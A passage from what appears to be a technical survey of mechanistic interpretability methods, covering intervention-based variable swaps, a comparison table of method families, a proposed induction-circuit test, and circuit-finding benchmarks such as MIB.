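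Redundancy affects directions as well as heads. Engels and colleagues averaged out everything outside the circle because other subspaces might hold a copy of the day that would counteract the edit. This showed that the circle is enough to represent the day, but not how much the intact model relies on it. Claude's boundary heads usually come in sets of about three, with sets in several layers, so the model might still detect the end of a line after losing the directions that one head uses. To test whether the circuit needs those directions, a method would have to remove them from all the boundary heads at once.

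### Swapping an intermediate value

If Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by first computing 14, it should be possible to copy that 14 from one prompt to another. Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace for the result in each task, then copied its contents from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months. The model answered February about as reliably as it answers month questions without intervention. When they copied from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers when copied into addition prompts, so the subspace holds the sum and not just the month.

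The swap also shows where a calculation goes wrong. On month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, copying the subspace from these questions into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which a test of the final output would not have shown.

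A swap with a weak effect is harder to interpret, because it may have missed part of the route. When Darade and Thorat swapped the requested digit position in every layer of their base-conversion model, nearly all answers changed to match the donor prompt. Swapping it in one layer changed only 68% of them.

### How present methods compare

The table compares six families of methods against the seven requirements. Ahmad and colleagues use singular-direction masks, and Saurez and colleagues use answer-token directions. Channel tracing covers the work of Merullo and colleagues, Franco and Crovella, and Chen and colleagues. The last column covers VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

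The marks are judgements from the studies above, not published scores. "Met" means researchers have shown the ability in at least one transformer, and "untested" includes requirements that a method leaves out.

| Requirement | Singular-direction masks | Channel tracing | Answer-token directions | DAS | Transcoder graphs | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query–key pairs | Met: each QK piece is a pair | Met: signals consist of pairs | Partly: scores queries and keys separately | Untested: finds variables, not what reads them | Partly: needs the extension to attention scores | Met: pairs query and key pieces |
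| 2. Chains | Untested: records no links | Partly: no one method traces Q, K and V links by direction | Partly: final position only | Partly: one chosen place at a time | Partly: basic graphs omit Q and K links | Partly: links rest on gradients |
| 3. Subspaces and curves | Partly: penalises each direction separately | Partly: found no distinct directions for the induction key | Untested: one direction per pair of answers | Met: allows subspaces of any size | Partly: several features can cover a curve | Partly: several pieces can span a subspace |
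| 4. Selection per input | Untested: one mask per task | Met: can choose directions on each prompt | Partly: scores depend on the prompt pair | Untested: one subspace per task | Met: few features are active at once | Met: predicts importance at each token |
| 5. Products and thresholds | Untested: runs them without explaining them | Partly: splits scores before softmax, omits MLPs | Partly: credits Q, K and V jointly | Untested: skips the steps between variables | Partly: has thresholds but no products | Partly: has a first measure of MLP interactions |
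| 6. Joint interventions | Partly: trains masks together but can drop duplicates | Partly: edits a few heads together | Untested: scores parts without removing them | Partly: can swap several chosen places | Untested: doesn't train on joint removals | Partly: a long adversarial search still breaks it |
| 7. Variable swaps | Partly: the gender swap needed amplifying | Partly: changed 35% of IOI answers | Untested: steers outputs only | Met: swaps variables by design | Partly: features led to a swap of the line count | Untested: removes pieces only |

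No family of methods meets every requirement, but some could compensate for each other's weaknesses. DAS handles subspaces and swaps well, and parameter decomposition is better suited to pairs and to selecting parts for each input. One could use DAS to find a variable, then check which subcomponents write to its subspace and which read from it.

Feucht and colleagues did something similar with neurons. They chose the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output directions overlapped most with the subspace that DAS had found for the sum. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

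### A test on the induction circuit

The induction circuit is a good test case for a direction-based method because its mechanism is known but the directions that link its two heads are not. In the sequence A B … C D … A, the model should predict B next. The following procedure would test whether a set of directions carries the identity of the preceding token.

1. *Find the written directions.* Multiply the induction head's QK matrix by the previous-token head's OV matrix and take the SVD of the product:

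$$W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top$$

The previous-token head reads its input along $b_k$ and writes the result along $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, b_k$.

2. *Find the key directions that read them.* A query component along $a_k$ makes the induction head read its keys along $W_{QK}^\top a_k$. If $x_A$ is the vector at the final A, the $k$-th pair adds $\sigma_k (a_k \cdot x_A)(b_k \cdot e(A))$ to the score of B's position. Rank the pairs by how much they raise this score above the scores of other positions.

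3. *Remove only those pairs.* Subtract their terms from the induction head's scores and leave everything else alone. In the example above, removing 4 of the 6 points of matching score lowers the weight on B's position from 0.98 to 0.45. As a control, remove the same number of other pairs.

4. *Swap their content between prompts.* Take a second prompt, C E … A F … A, with its tokens in matching positions. Along the chosen directions, replace the records in the induction head's keys with those from the second prompt. The record at B's position now indicates that C came before, and the record at D's position indicates that A did. The model should answer D, which is the correct answer to neither prompt. If it still answers B, the chosen directions probably miss part of the signal.

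5. *Check that other behaviour survives.* Apply the edit to text without repeats and to other tasks that use the same heads. Deleting the previous-token head's whole output could harm any head that reads it, but an edit to one head's scores should do much less damage.

GPT-2 small has several induction heads, so steps 3 and 4 should also cover all of them together. The swap needs to work on tokens that weren't used to choose the directions, since a true matching mechanism should handle any token. In models with rotary position embeddings, the product in step 1 depends on the distance between the two positions, so it has to be calculated separately for different distances.

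Merullo and colleagues carried out much of this procedure for the query link between S-inhibition heads and a name mover. For the induction key, they found no direction that stood out as one to test. The SVD of the product takes both heads into account, so it might find pairs that a search through one head's singular directions misses. Increasing the number of pairs in step 3 would also show how wide the channel is.

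### What changes for modular addition

In the one-layer network that adds modulo 113, the sum of the two angles is in the MLP's neurons, and the output matrices read it from there. Because no second head reads the sum, steps 1 and 2 have to find a plane for each frequency, as Nanda and colleagues did, instead of a link between two heads.

The swap also has to keep the planes consistent. To change the stored sum from $s$ to $s'$, we rotate the plane for each frequency $k$ by the angle $w_k(s' - s)$. Suppose we want to change the sum from 2 to 3 in the earlier example modulo 7, but rotate only the first of the three planes. Candidate 2 still scores $0.62 + 1 + 1 = 2.62$, while candidate 3 scores only $1 - 0.22 - 0.90 = -0.12$. The model would still output 2, and someone who tested one plane at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them holds the sum. Rotating all three gives candidate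 3 the full score of 3.

Feucht and colleagues made this kind of edit in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on ordinary addition to find the circles for several periods, then set all the circles they selected for a task to a new sum. For example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally matched the new sum, even though the probes' training data included no questions about months. But they had to scale the circles to ten times their usual size, so other parts of the activation probably encode the sum too.

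These swaps test the result of the multiplication but not the multiplication itself. For that, we can change $a$ alone, $b$ alone and both together, and compare a neuron's activation $f$ in the four cases:

$$f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b')$$

If the neuron only adds a contribution from each number, the result is 0. If it multiplies their cosines, the result is $(C_a - C_{a'})(C_b - C_{b'})$, which is 1 when both cosines change from 0.5 to −0.5. The absolute value in the pizza procedure can also give a non-zero result, so four cases aren't enough to identify the operation. But there are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs of numbers, few enough to test them all.

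### Known circuits and benchmarks

Methods are hard to grade on GPT-2 small because nobody knows the complete circuit for any task. Tracr avoids this by compiling short programs into transformer weights, so that every step has a known place. Mondorf and colleagues used compiled programs to check their masks. However, Tracr normally gives each variable its own coordinates. A method could succeed on these models and still fail when variables share dimensions or several heads do the same job. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to implement known circuits, which gives them more natural weights than Tracr's.

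*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two tracks. The tracks cover IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model with a known IOI circuit to check directly whether a method finds the right edges.

The first track asks for circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

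$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means they behave like the full model. If faithfulness were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD 0.2. Leaving out the negative name movers, for example, could improve CPR but worsen CMD. CMD is therefore the better score for explaining the whole circuit.

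The second track tests how well methods locate where a model stores a given variable, by swapping values at the proposed location. DAS did best. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, did no better than individual neurons. In the first track, the best methods estimated effects from gradients or learned a mask.

A later competition on the same benchmark improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped in the circuit track, while non-linear methods substantially improved results in the variable track. The variable-track gains may not reflect the model's own computation because, as Sutter and colleagues warned, a flexible enough function can compute a variable that the model hasn't computed.

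Neither track tests whether a method can isolate a chain of variables. The first scores a method on finding the right components and edges, regardless of what passes along them. In the second, a method has to locate a variable but not the component that wrote it or the one that will read it. A method could do well on both and still fail to identify the directions that connect a previous-token head to an induction head. A more suitable benchmark would include models with known links between directions, some narrow and some wide, and would also measure how much each edit damages other behaviour.

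### Are directions the right unit?

There are good reasons to doubt that directions are the best way to describe every computation. When Gupta and colleagues moved a weekday's vector around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day's position and quickly between days. Seven regions with boundaries might describe this better than a plane, but a list of directions doesn't include boundaries.

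Directions can also make a simple variable look complicated. Learned features split Claude's character count into ten overlapping ranges, each with its own direction. That description is accurate, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that it imposes a "complexity tax", since a one-parameter curve describes the count more simply.

Apart from normalisation, the components of a transformer communicate only by adding vectors to the residual stream and reading it through matrices. A later head responds only to the part of a variable that lies in the subspace it reads, whatever the variable's shape. Directions are therefore a natural way to describe the connections between a circuit's components, even if curves, regions or neurons better describe what happens at each step. The boundary heads fit this description well, because the count and the width lie on curves but the head compares them through a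 single QK matrix.

The evidence for regions is also limited so far. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the logits of weekday names account for much of the step-like pattern, and that weekdays are more likely than most concepts to form separate states because there are only seven of them. When they steered the model close to its output, the behaviour changed more smoothly.

Describing a link by its directions is useful only if the link uses few of them. If the link between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 small used all 64 dimensions equally, listing the directions would add little to naming the two heads.
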